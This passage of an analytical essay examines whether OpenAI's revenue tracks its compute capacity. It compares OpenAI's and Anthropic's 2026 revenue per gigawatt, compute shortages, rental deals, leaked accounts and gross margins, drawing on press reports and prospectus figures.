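| | Annual revenue |
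|---|---|
| Shortage, with prices unchanged | $13.0 billion |
| Shortage, with prices 9.5% higher | $14.2 billion |
| Enough compute to serve everyone at the old prices | $15.6 billion |

In this example, the lack of compute costs OpenAI $2.6 billion if it keeps its prices the same, but raising them would recover almost half of that loss. Higher prices would recover more if demand were less sensitive to price.

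OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the GPT-4o price, and $150 per million output tokens. Prices that high reduce the use of an expensive model whether or not chips are scarce. But when OpenAI ran out of GPUs, it kept the price of Plus at $20 and made subscribers wait or limited how much they could use.

OpenAI had sensible reasons not to raise its monthly fee. The GPT-4.5 shortage was expected to last about a week, and few companies would change a monthly fee for that. A higher flat fee is also a poor way to save compute, because it drives away light users first and leaves the heavy users, who need the most chips and whom usage limits affect directly.

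Competition may give OpenAI a longer-term reason to keep prices low and accept some queues. Altman told Thompson that most people will want one AI service for their whole lives, at home and at work. If he is right, a customer lost to Gemini over a few dollars may be gone for years. But he also told Thompson that he didn't expect one company to take the whole consumer market, which would make lost customers somewhat easier to win back.

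Demand also exceeds capacity partly because prices are low, and almost any company would run short of compute if its prices were low enough. So even good evidence of a shortage at $20 a month wouldn't show that OpenAI could have sold much more at prices that covered the cost of new data centers.

### The data that would decide it

OpenAI almost certainly has the records to settle much of this question, but it publishes very few of them. Data on refused requests would be a good start if OpenAI separated them by plan and recorded what each person did next. Hitting a limit costs OpenAI revenue if the person cancels or moves to Gemini, but not if they come back an hour later, and it increases revenue if they upgrade to Pro.

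OpenAI's public status page can't show whether more compute would have brought faster growth, because it reports availability in aggregate across all plans, models and types of error. Faults also look like rationing from outside. On 12 September 2025, some ChatGPT users reached their GPT-4o limits earlier than expected, and OpenAI's *Increased Number of Users Reporting Rate Limit Errors with GPT-4o Model* (2025) shows that the company resolved the problem within 46 minutes of announcing its investigation. A simple count of refusals would include such incidents.

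Waiting lists would help show lost sales mainly among business customers, who sign contracts for a stated volume. Signed orders that OpenAI couldn't fill would be strong evidence, much stronger than a list of people who had only entered an email address, since joining such a list is free.

To show whether OpenAI was short of compute, utilization figures would have to be hourly and cover only the chips that serve customers. Figures for the whole fleet would be little use, because research can fill any chips that customers leave idle. If the chips serving customers were full day and night for months, OpenAI was short of compute. If they were full only on weekday afternoons, or for a week after each launch, OpenAI had only a small shortage.

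The best evidence would be a comparison of daily sales with the capacity available each day, since the date a new data center starts up has little to do with demand that week. Compute was holding sales back if paid usage, new subscriptions and upgrades jumped each time new capacity came into service, but not if they continued at the same rate.

The GPT-4.5 rollout may have produced a small experiment on whether more compute would have brought faster growth. OpenAI gave Plus subscribers the model over several days to avoid straining its servers, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT Plus Users in Phases*. If OpenAI chose the order more or less at random, it could compare cancellations and upgrades between subscribers who got the model on the first day and subscribers who were still waiting.

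## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 as a test of the argument

Friar's figures end in December 2025, so she could not have fitted her argument to the events of 2026. That year is also a harder test than the three years she used, because growth rates changed. OpenAI's growth slowed in the spring and then picked up sharply, while its main rival, Anthropic, overtook it in revenue, probably with less compute.

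### OpenAI's revenue against its forecast capacity

OpenAI's recognized revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.7 billion in the second and about $10 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*.

OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $21.4 billion. If revenue had kept tripling every year, it would have been $6.2 billion, $8.1 billion and $10.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Actual revenue was 7% below that path in the first quarter and 17% below it in the second, then recovered to within 6% of it in the third.

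Capacity is harder to establish, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for any date in 2026. It told investors in April that it had identified more than 8 GW, but that figure included sites that were not yet running. The best substitute comes from Epoch AI, which wrote in May that some third parties expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

The table below is based on the assumption that capacity rises in equal steps from 1.9 GW to somewhere in that range. It shows each quarter's recognized revenue multiplied by four, for comparison with full-year revenue.

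| Period | Revenue at an annual rate | Average capacity (forecast for 2026) | Revenue per average gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 1.25 GW | $10.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $22.8 billion | 2.3 to 2.4 GW | $9.5 to $10.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $26.8 billion | 3.1 to 3.4 GW | $7.8 to $8.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 3.8 to 4.5 GW | $9.0 to $10.4 billion |

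If the forecast is right, revenue stayed fairly close to $10 billion per gigawatt, with a dip in the second quarter. The figures for 2026 would be roughly a tenth higher if capacity grew by a steady percentage, because more of the increase would have come late in the year.

Dividing the run rate by the capacity in place, as Friar does, gives a similar result. The run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, when OpenAI would have had 4.7 to 5.7 GW on the same assumptions. That is $8.8 to $10.5 billion per gigawatt, down from $11.3 billion at the end of 2025.

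Premise 1, that revenue tracks compute, held up reasonably well outside the years Friar chose, but only if one accepts a forecast made in the spring. OpenAI apparently finished 2025 with about a fifth less capacity than it had planned. A similar shortfall in 2026 would leave it with 4 to 4.8 GW at year-end and put November's figure at $11 to $13 billion per gigawatt.

The match is looser by other measures of compute. Epoch AI cites testimony in which Brockman put OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, one-fourth of November's annualized run rate, revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, or 70 cents per dollar spent on compute, down from 80 cents in 2025. Epoch also expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, because newer chips do more work per watt. If so, revenue per H100-equivalent had fallen by about a third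 by November, after declining in the previous two years.

### The missed targets

On 27 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several of its monthly revenue targets for 2026. It had lost ground to Anthropic among software developers and large companies, according to Bloomberg's summary, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Friar had told other company leaders she was worried OpenAI might be unable to pay for its compute contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

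Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". In the quoted words, they respond to the suggestion of a rift between them but don't dispute that OpenAI had missed its targets. The weak second quarter is also consistent with the report.

Friar's reported worry is hard to reconcile with premise 4, that the relation between compute and revenue will continue. If revenue reliably grew with compute, Friar would have had little reason to think slow revenue growth and large compute bills were likely to occur together. But the account comes from unnamed people, and a finance chief who fully believed the January essay would still be expected to ask what happens if it is wrong.

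The reason given for the missed targets matters more for the argument. OpenAI reportedly missed them because customers preferred a competitor, whereas a company short of compute misses its targets because it can't serve everyone who wants to buy. Both could apply, but the Journal's summary mentions only the competition.

Kitson attributes the third-quarter recovery to stronger models, price changes and AI agents for professional work. Some of this was under way by April, when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had three million weekly users, up from two million less than a month earlier.

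On the forecast, new capacity explains only part of the recovery, because average capacity grew by 25% to 30% between the second and third quarters while revenue grew by 49%. OpenAI must therefore have earned 15% to 19% more from each gigawatt, even though it cut the prices of two GPT‑5.6 models at the end of July. The efficiency gains it reported that month were large enough to account for this increase. OpenAI could also have earned more per gigawatt by using compute that had been idle in the spring or by moving compute from research to customers.

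The quarterly figures alone therefore can't rule out a compute shortage in the spring. A large data center may also have opened in the summer, in which case capacity grew less evenly than assumed in the table. Still, reports attribute both the slowdown and the recovery to how attractive OpenAI's products were.

### "Compute is the ballgame"

OpenAI gave its investors a different picture of its competition with Anthropic. On 8 April, it sent them a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reported its contents the same week. OpenAI set its own capacity beside its estimates of Anthropic's:

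| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | no figure | 3 to 4 GW |
| 2027 | "low-double-digit" gigawatts | 7 to 8 GW |

OpenAI, which was planning for 30 GW by 2030, wrote that the gap was widening and mattered "because compute is now a product constraint". Its reasoning was similar to Friar's flywheel, but OpenAI now used it to predict which of two companies would do better.

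The memo was also a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In December 2025, Amodei had said some companies were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, and in February he added that they seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". According to Quartz, OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's caution now looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Amodei in effect answered in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center.

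OpenAI had obvious reasons to make the comparison. Both companies were moving toward stock market listings, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes that the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of a more powerful model, Mythos. According to Quartz, Anthropic's share of American companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. Compute was one of the few measures where OpenAI still clearly led.

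A low estimate of Anthropic's capacity helped OpenAI claim a lead, so there is reason to suspect that 1.4 GW is too low. But a low estimate is also awkward for OpenAI, because it implies that Anthropic was earning more revenue from each gigawatt.

### How much compute Anthropic had

Epoch AI calls OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity potentially biased but bases its own estimate on it because it has no better figure. Epoch's range is 1.0 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Amazon built a group of data centers for Anthropic called Project Rainier, and its main campus in Indiana alone had more than 600 megawatts of IT power by late 2025. Anthropic also rented a good deal of capacity elsewhere, so its total is unlikely to have been much below 1 GW.

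Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. If both had paid the same per gigawatt, Anthropic would have had only 0.8 GW, less than the figure in OpenAI's memo. Epoch suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that Anthropic may have paid less per gigawatt because it relied heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google.

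The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) is at the high end, with an estimate of 2 GW for the start of 2026. It derived this figure from Anthropic's announced deals and warns that the timing could be imprecise. Estimates for the end of 2026 range from 3 GW, the bottom of OpenAI's range, to 6 GW, the top of the third-party forecasts that Epoch cites.

Gigawatts are a fair basis for comparing the two companies' compute. Epoch's central estimate is that Anthropic had 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, only about 6% fewer than OpenAI.

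### Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt

Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025. It announced in early April that this had passed $30 billion, and by May it was $47 billion, according to Fortune. Epoch notes that tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold in a year, which almost certainly can't last.

Recognized revenue confirms the surge. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing, which put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter accounted for $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended filing put third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion.

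The next table uses two paths for Anthropic's capacity during 2026. The low path rises in equal steps from 1.4 to 3 GW, and the high path from 2 to 6 GW. Revenue is what Anthropic booked in each quarter, and capacity is the quarter's average. The last two columns show annualized revenue (quarterly revenue times four) divided by capacity.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's average capacity | Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt | OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt |
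|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 1.6 to 2.5 GW | $7.5 to $11.7 billion | $9.5 to $10.0 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.0 to 3.5 GW | $13.3 to $23.2 billion | $7.8 to $8.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 2.4 to 4.5 GW | $15.1 to $28.3 billion | $9.0 to $10.4 billion |

The capacity estimates are poor, but the result doesn't depend on them much. Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt in the third quarter would have been as low as $10 billion only if its capacity had averaged 6.8 GW, which is more than the highest forecast for the end of the year. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, but counting only its own share would lower its revenue by just 6% to 10%.

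At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less per gigawatt than OpenAI. Its run rate was $6.4 billion per gigawatt using OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, or $9 billion using the low end of Epoch's range, while OpenAI earned over $10 billion per gigawatt. Within six months, Anthropic was earning at least 50% more per gigawatt than OpenAI.

Two companies selling similar products, and renting similar hardware from some of the same suppliers, earned very different amounts per gigawatt. Anthropic's own ratio also changed too fast for compute to explain. This is the clearest evidence in 2026 against treating Friar's ratio as a general rule. It doesn't contradict her figures, since she wrote only about OpenAI, but it suggests that the steady $10 billion per gigawatt reflected how OpenAI ran its business in those years.

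### Compute costs in Anthropic's prospectus

Published accounts of the prospectus give Anthropic's compute in dollars, which avoids having to estimate gigawatts. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

Over the year to that second quarter, revenue grew by 1,368%, to 14.7 times its earlier level, and compute costs grew by 300%, to 4 times theirs. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute spending is therefore ln 14.7 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.9, which means each doubling of spending came with nearly a fourfold rise in revenue. The same calculation for OpenAI gave 1.44 between 2024 and 2025. The two cost measures may not cover exactly the same things, but the difference between the elasticities is large.

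Compute costs rose about 70%, from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second, while revenue rose by nearly 150%.

Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It would therefore have ordered most of the capacity it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and the middle of 2025. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $376 million, and it could not have sized those orders for quarterly sales 30 times as high. The company admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs.

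Anthropic's growth comes close to the kind of evidence that OpenAI's smooth growth couldn't provide. Anthropic's capacity was largely settled before demand surged, yet its revenue more than doubled in a quarter. Compute did not hold that revenue to a fixed amount per gigawatt, though it may still have kept it below what customers were ready to spend.

### How Anthropic earned more from each gigawatt

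The most likely explanation is that Anthropic used more of its compute for paying customers. Most of its users are companies and subscribers. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of free users, and only about 28% of its compute in 2025 went to paying users. OpenAI earned about $37 billion for each gigawatt that served those paying users.

If Anthropic earned the same $37 billion from each gigawatt that served its paying customers, it would have needed 36% of its compute for them to reach its second-quarter revenue on the high capacity path, or 63% on the low one. Using 36% is believable for a company with few free users. Using 63% would leave little for research, and the low path would require 76% by the third quarter. Either Anthropic was earning more than $37 billion per gigawatt from paying customers or, more likely, the low path is too low. OpenAI made its estimate a month before Anthropic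 began renting data centers from SpaceX.

Anthropic may also have charged more per unit of compute. The surge came mostly from coding and other work that AI agents do for businesses, and taekim writes that customers paid premium prices for this work. A company will pay far more for an hour of programming than most people will pay for an hour of conversation, even if both use the same chips.

In the memo, OpenAI presented its free users as a benefit of having more compute, since it could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people instead of charging them for scarce access. That is a reasonable use of compute, but if two companies can earn such different amounts by choosing different customers, revenue depends heavily on that choice as well as on capacity.

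### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic's results also contain the best evidence for the other half of Friar's argument, that a shortage of compute can hold a company back. Anthropic writes in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Here Anthropic is stating premise 2 of Friar's argument about itself, more plainly than she did in her essay.

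The statement deserves more weight than an interview because a company can face lawsuits over false claims in a prospectus. But it also makes Anthropic look good to buyers of the shares, who would like to hear that customers are waiting. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Users had noticed the shortage well before the filing. The newsletter taekim, writing about the memo in April, attributed frequent outages of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to too much demand. Ben Thompson, the analyst who had interviewed Altman the previous autumn, suggested that Anthropic might have released Mythos only to a handful of partner companies because it lacked the capacity to offer it to everyone. OpenAI also pointed its investors to this suggestion. Asked about the memo, Anthropic referred reporters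 to an earlier statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, that the company was making its largest compute commitment yet to keep pace with growth. The new capacity, about 3.5 GW through Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, would start to arrive only in 2027.

Anthropic couldn't wait that long, so in May it made a deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

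Epoch thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium for the chips, which suggests how badly it wanted them. If the $15 billion covered only Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. But even if that part were as large as Colossus 1, the price would be about $2.85 an hour, while OpenAI was paying around $1.75 at the end of 2025. Rental prices across the market had risen by about 30% during 2026, which explains only some of the difference.

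A company pays such a premium only if it expects the extra compute to earn more than the going rate or fears losing customers without it. Anthropic also kept buying. Between May and October, it signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first deal alone would have been worth at most about $55 billion through 2029.

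Anthropic's longer contracts grew just as fast. By the end of June 2026, it had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of goods and services, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Over the same period, its signed leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. OpenAI was therefore right in April that Anthropic had bought too little compute, and Anthropic's later commitments suggest that it agreed.

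OpenAI's forecast of the consequences was less accurate, at least for the next two quarters. It had told investors that scale was "now a real differentiator", and taekim concluded that OpenAI's compute might let it earn much more revenue than Anthropic. In the quarter that had just begun, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion.

Both findings can be true because average and marginal revenue are different. Anthropic earned more from its average gigawatt than OpenAI did, and it may also have had customers waiting for the next one. One would expect a company short of compute to have high revenue per gigawatt, since it has to keep its chips busy and give them to the customers who pay most. OpenAI's steadier, lower ratio is what one would expect if it had enough compute to give a lot of it away.

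### After Anthropic bought more compute

If a lack of compute had been limiting Anthropic's sales, they should have jumped when the rented capacity came into service. Sales rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.9 billion rise in the second, and quarterly growth fell from about 150% to 46%. Growth of 46% a quarter would still more than quadruple sales in a year, and Anthropic could hardly have kept up the earlier pace, but the third quarter shows no sign of a large backlog of customers suddenly being served.

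Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes Anthropic's return to a loss to $5 billion of compute rented on short terms. If all $5.4 billion of added revenue came from that compute, each dollar spent on it brought in about $1.08, compared with $2.07 for the average dollar spent on compute in the second quarter. This estimate is rough. The return on the new compute could be higher, because some of the short-term compute may already have been in use by June, or lower, because some of the added revenue surely came from other causes.

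The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to the models. Anthropic's models had slipped for a time in practical quality relative to competitors, users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. None of these explanations involves a shortage of chips.

OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter that Anthropic's slowed down, but the totals don't quite support the conclusion that customers simply moved from one to the other. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from 55% in the first quarter to 37% in the second and stayed at 37% in the third, and both companies added billions of dollars in sales.

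The biggest change between the spring and the autumn was in the relative appeal of the two companies' models. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest when its products were ahead and its compute was scarcest, and more slowly once it had more compute and stronger competition. Anthropic might well have earned more if it had gotten compute faster in the spring, when its customers were experiencing outages. By the time much of the new capacity arrived, some of those customers had a good alternative.

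## Whether the revenue covers the cost of the compute

Revenue can grow in proportion to compute without covering its cost. If a gigawatt costs $14 billion a year and brings in $11 billion, then increasing capacity tenfold increases both the revenue and the loss tenfold. Friar's chart would look the same whether OpenAI made or lost money on each gigawatt, because it compares revenue with capacity and leaves out what the capacity cost.

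### Cost and revenue per average gigawatt

If OpenAI's capacity grew by the same percentage every month in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, its average for the year was (1.9 − 0.6) ÷ ln(1.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.13 GW. The same formula gives 0.36 GW for 2024. The cloud spending figures come from press reports, and the recognized revenue figures come from the leaked accounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
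| Average capacity | 0.36 GW | 1.13 GW |
| Cloud spending per average gigawatt | $18.7 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Recognized revenue per average gigawatt | $10.2 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Shortfall per average gigawatt | $8.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Total shortfall | $3.1 billion | $3.2 billion |

The averages of 0.4 and 1.25 GW used earlier assume that capacity grew in equal steps. Making that assumption here would lower every figure per gigawatt by about a tenth, but it wouldn't change the total shortfall, which doesn't depend on capacity. The 2024 cloud bill matters more. If it was $5.8 billion rather than $6.8 billion, a gigawatt cost $15.9 billion that year and the total shortfall was $2.1 billion.

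OpenAI's revenue came much closer to covering the cost of its compute in 2025, but because it had three times as many gigawatts, the total shortfall didn't shrink. OpenAI would have needed 25% more revenue per gigawatt to pay for compute alone.

### What published contracts imply

OpenAI's largest contract with a known yearly price is with Oracle, which the venture investor Tunguz lists at $60 billion a year for five years. OpenAI and Oracle announced in July 2025 that they would develop 4.5 GW of capacity together. If the contract covers that capacity, the price is $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, slightly less than OpenAI paid on average in 2025. But if the 4.5 GW is facility power, only about 3.2 GW would reach the computing equipment at a power usage effectiveness of 1.4, and the yearly price would be $18.7 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

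Rental prices for single chips are another check. Epoch AI assumes that a large AI developer paid about $1.95 an hour for an H100-equivalent in 2024. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 688,000 H100s, so renting that many for a year at that price costs $11.8 billion. OpenAI's figure for 2024 works out to $3.10 an hour, close to the roughly $3 that H100s cost on one-year rentals in 2023. OpenAI may have been paying 2023 prices on older contracts, or the bill may include storage, networking and other services.

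The price of compute seems unlikely to fall very far without cheaper hardware. Tunguz uses an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt for AI chips and related equipment, and gives their useful life as three to five years. The hardware alone therefore costs $7 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year, before the building, electricity, interest and the cloud company's profit. To cover its compute costs, OpenAI will probably have to rely mostly on earning more per gigawatt.

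### The cost lines in the leaked accounts

Compute is only about half of what OpenAI spends. The audited accounts that Zitron published give the rest:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | 2025, per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times | $100 |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times | $57 |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times | $147 |
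| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times | $44 |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 times | $12 |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 times | $160 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For OpenAI, this is mostly the cost of running models. Research and development includes training compute and researchers' pay.

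The operating loss more than doubled in dollars, but it fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue because revenue grew faster than total costs.

The accounts also show a much larger net loss, $38.5 billion, but it is a poor measure of whether revenue covers the cost of compute. OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025 and recorded a $41.55 billion loss because the value of certain investors' claims on it had changed. The net loss was $60.35 billion before OpenAI assigned part of it to other shareholders, and subtracting the $41.55 billion leaves $18.8 billion, close to the operating loss. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss without this adjustment at about $8 billion and considers that a better reflection of the business, but the figure looks too low.

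### Compute margin and gross margin

OpenAI's finances look much better when measured by compute margin, which subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users from revenue. This margin doubled from roughly 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, according to The Information's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise to lower rental prices for computing power, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier.

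OpenAI's accounts show $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 and a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 43%. About $4.5 billion of that cost went on running models for paying users. Subtracting only this amount from revenue gives a full-year compute margin of 66%. The other $3 billion explains why the gross margin is lower.

Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales could explain most of that $3 billion. If Microsoft received 20% of all sales, its share was $2.6 billion, and Sevilla and colleagues note that accountants would normally count such a payment as a cost of revenue. The cost of serving free users is another possible explanation. PitchBook (2026) estimates it at about $2.9 billion, while Sevilla and colleagues put it at around $4 billion for 2025.

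Compute for paying users, compute for free users and Microsoft's share of revenue add up to between $10 billion and $11 billion, well above the $7.5 billion in the accounts. Unless Microsoft's share was much smaller than 20%, OpenAI must have recorded some of these costs on another line. Some of the compute for free users may be in sales and marketing, but Microsoft charged OpenAI only $0.53 billion under that heading. Counting all three costs against revenue would leave a gross margin of 15% to 23%.

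The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that OpenAI's own adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, far below the 46% OpenAI had forecast. In the company's accounts, gross margin rose from 28% to 43% over the same period. The two measures evidently classify costs differently, so whether serving customers became more or less profitable in 2025 depends on which one is used.

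According to The Decoder, OpenAI missed its forecast because demand for ChatGPT and its developer services exceeded expectations, and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. This supports Friar's claim that compute was scarce. It also means that some of the extra compute she wanted would have cost more than average, so the added revenue would have had to cover a higher cost.

Using other documents, Zitron reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference with Microsoft alone in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than OpenAI's cost of revenue for the full year. If the fourth quarter cost as much as the third, the year's total was $12.3 billion, or 94% of revenue.

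This could plausibly be consistent with the accounts, because researchers also run models to test them and to generate training data for new ones, and OpenAI could properly book that inference as research. The documents also seem to be incomplete or to use different definitions. Zitron calculated from Microsoft's share of revenue that OpenAI had earned at least $4.3 billion by September, but OpenAI told shareholders it had already earned that much by June. The documents are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI loses money on its customers, but they are a reason not to treat the 70% compute margin as the profit on each sale.

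Compute margin is also a poor measure of how efficiently a company uses its compute overall. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* reports The Information's finding that OpenAI had a better compute margin than Anthropic on paying customers, while Anthropic was more efficient in its total spending on servers. OpenAI's hundreds of millions of free users don't count in its compute margin, but it still has to rent chips for them.

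### The dispute over training costs

Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both argued that the losses come from training the next model. As Sevilla and colleagues summarize the argument, each model earns enough to cover its development, but the company meanwhile spends even more on its successor.

A company can in principle lose money even when each of its models earns more than it cost to develop. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $2 billion the following year, while the company spends $3 billion developing the next one. The company loses $1 billion that year, although the model earned twice its cost. If later models also earn twice their cost, the company will keep losing money as long as development costs more than double each year, and it will become profitable once they grow more slowly than that.

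The accounts allow a crude test. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, and one can compare that with its gross profit in 2025:

| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue | Gross profit | Per dollar of 2024 research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for paying users only | $8.6 billion | $1.10 |
| Cost of revenue in the accounts | $5.6 billion | $0.71 |
| Costs implied by the 33% adjusted gross margin | $4.3 billion | $0.55 |

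Only the most generous measure supports Altman's claim, and only barely. The test understates the return on OpenAI's 2024 research by leaving out its continuing benefit to later models, but it also overstates that return by counting some 2025 profit from models that OpenAI developed before 2024 or in 2025.

Sevilla and colleagues tried a narrower test, counting all of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was the leading model. It averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion in total. They put the cost of running the models at about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that, before counting research or payments to Microsoft.

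Sevilla and colleagues compare this gross profit with about $5 billion of research and development, their estimate of what OpenAI spent in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay that spending, but it was OpenAI's leading model for only four. They concede that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody can cleanly assign research to one model. The accounts that leaked later make the comparison a little worse, because OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, not the $15 billion they had assumed.

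The more basic objection is that OpenAI can't stop training. If customers stay only while its models are among the best, much of its research spending goes toward keeping existing sales. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that wears out quickly. PitchBook reports that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so OpenAI must win many new ones to keep its total from falling, and a competitor with a better model would make that harder.

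Some research does contribute to growth, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. But even without any spending on research and development, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, because its other costs came to $14.8 billion. It could probably have closed that gap by serving fewer free users or cutting its marketing, but that would have left no revenue for even a modest research program.

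### Which way the gap moved in 2026

Brockman forecast that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). If it does, and takes in about $35 billion, its revenue will fall about $15 billion short of its compute bill, nearly five times the 2025 shortfall. Compute spending would triple, while revenue would rise to 2.7 times its 2025 level. In 2025, revenue grew faster than compute spending.

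If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate to the forecast 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, it would average 3.2 to 3.6 GW for the year. Compute would then cost $14.0 to $15.6 billion per gigawatt of average capacity, about the same as in 2025, while revenue per gigawatt would fall from $11.6 billion to between $9.8 and $10.9 billion. The sharp fall in the cost of a gigawatt, the main reason the gap between cost and revenue narrowed in 2025, seems to have ended. This is consistent with the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices that Epoch AI reported in May.

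The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean serving customers has become less profitable. Sacra projects inference costs of $14.1 billion in 2026, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. If that is right, inference would take 28% of the $50 billion, and OpenAI would be spending about $36 billion on other compute, mostly for research, up from $8 billion the year before. Inference would take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 64 cents.

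On those figures, Altman's explanation looks more plausible than it did for 2025, since research would account for the whole increase in the shortfall. But the projection may be out of date, because OpenAI has since sold far more work by AI agents, which use a lot of compute, and has cut some prices. If inference made up half of the compute bill, as it did in 2025, it would cost $25 billion, or more than 70 cents per dollar of revenue.

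If the lower projection is correct, OpenAI would still have lost about $6 billion in 2026 had it kept research and development spending at its 2025 level of $19.18 billion and left marketing and administration spending unchanged. The loss would have been about $2 billion if the marketing budget already includes the compute for free users. Revenue probably would not have reached $35 billion if research spending had stayed flat, because the recovery in the third quarter came largely from stronger models.

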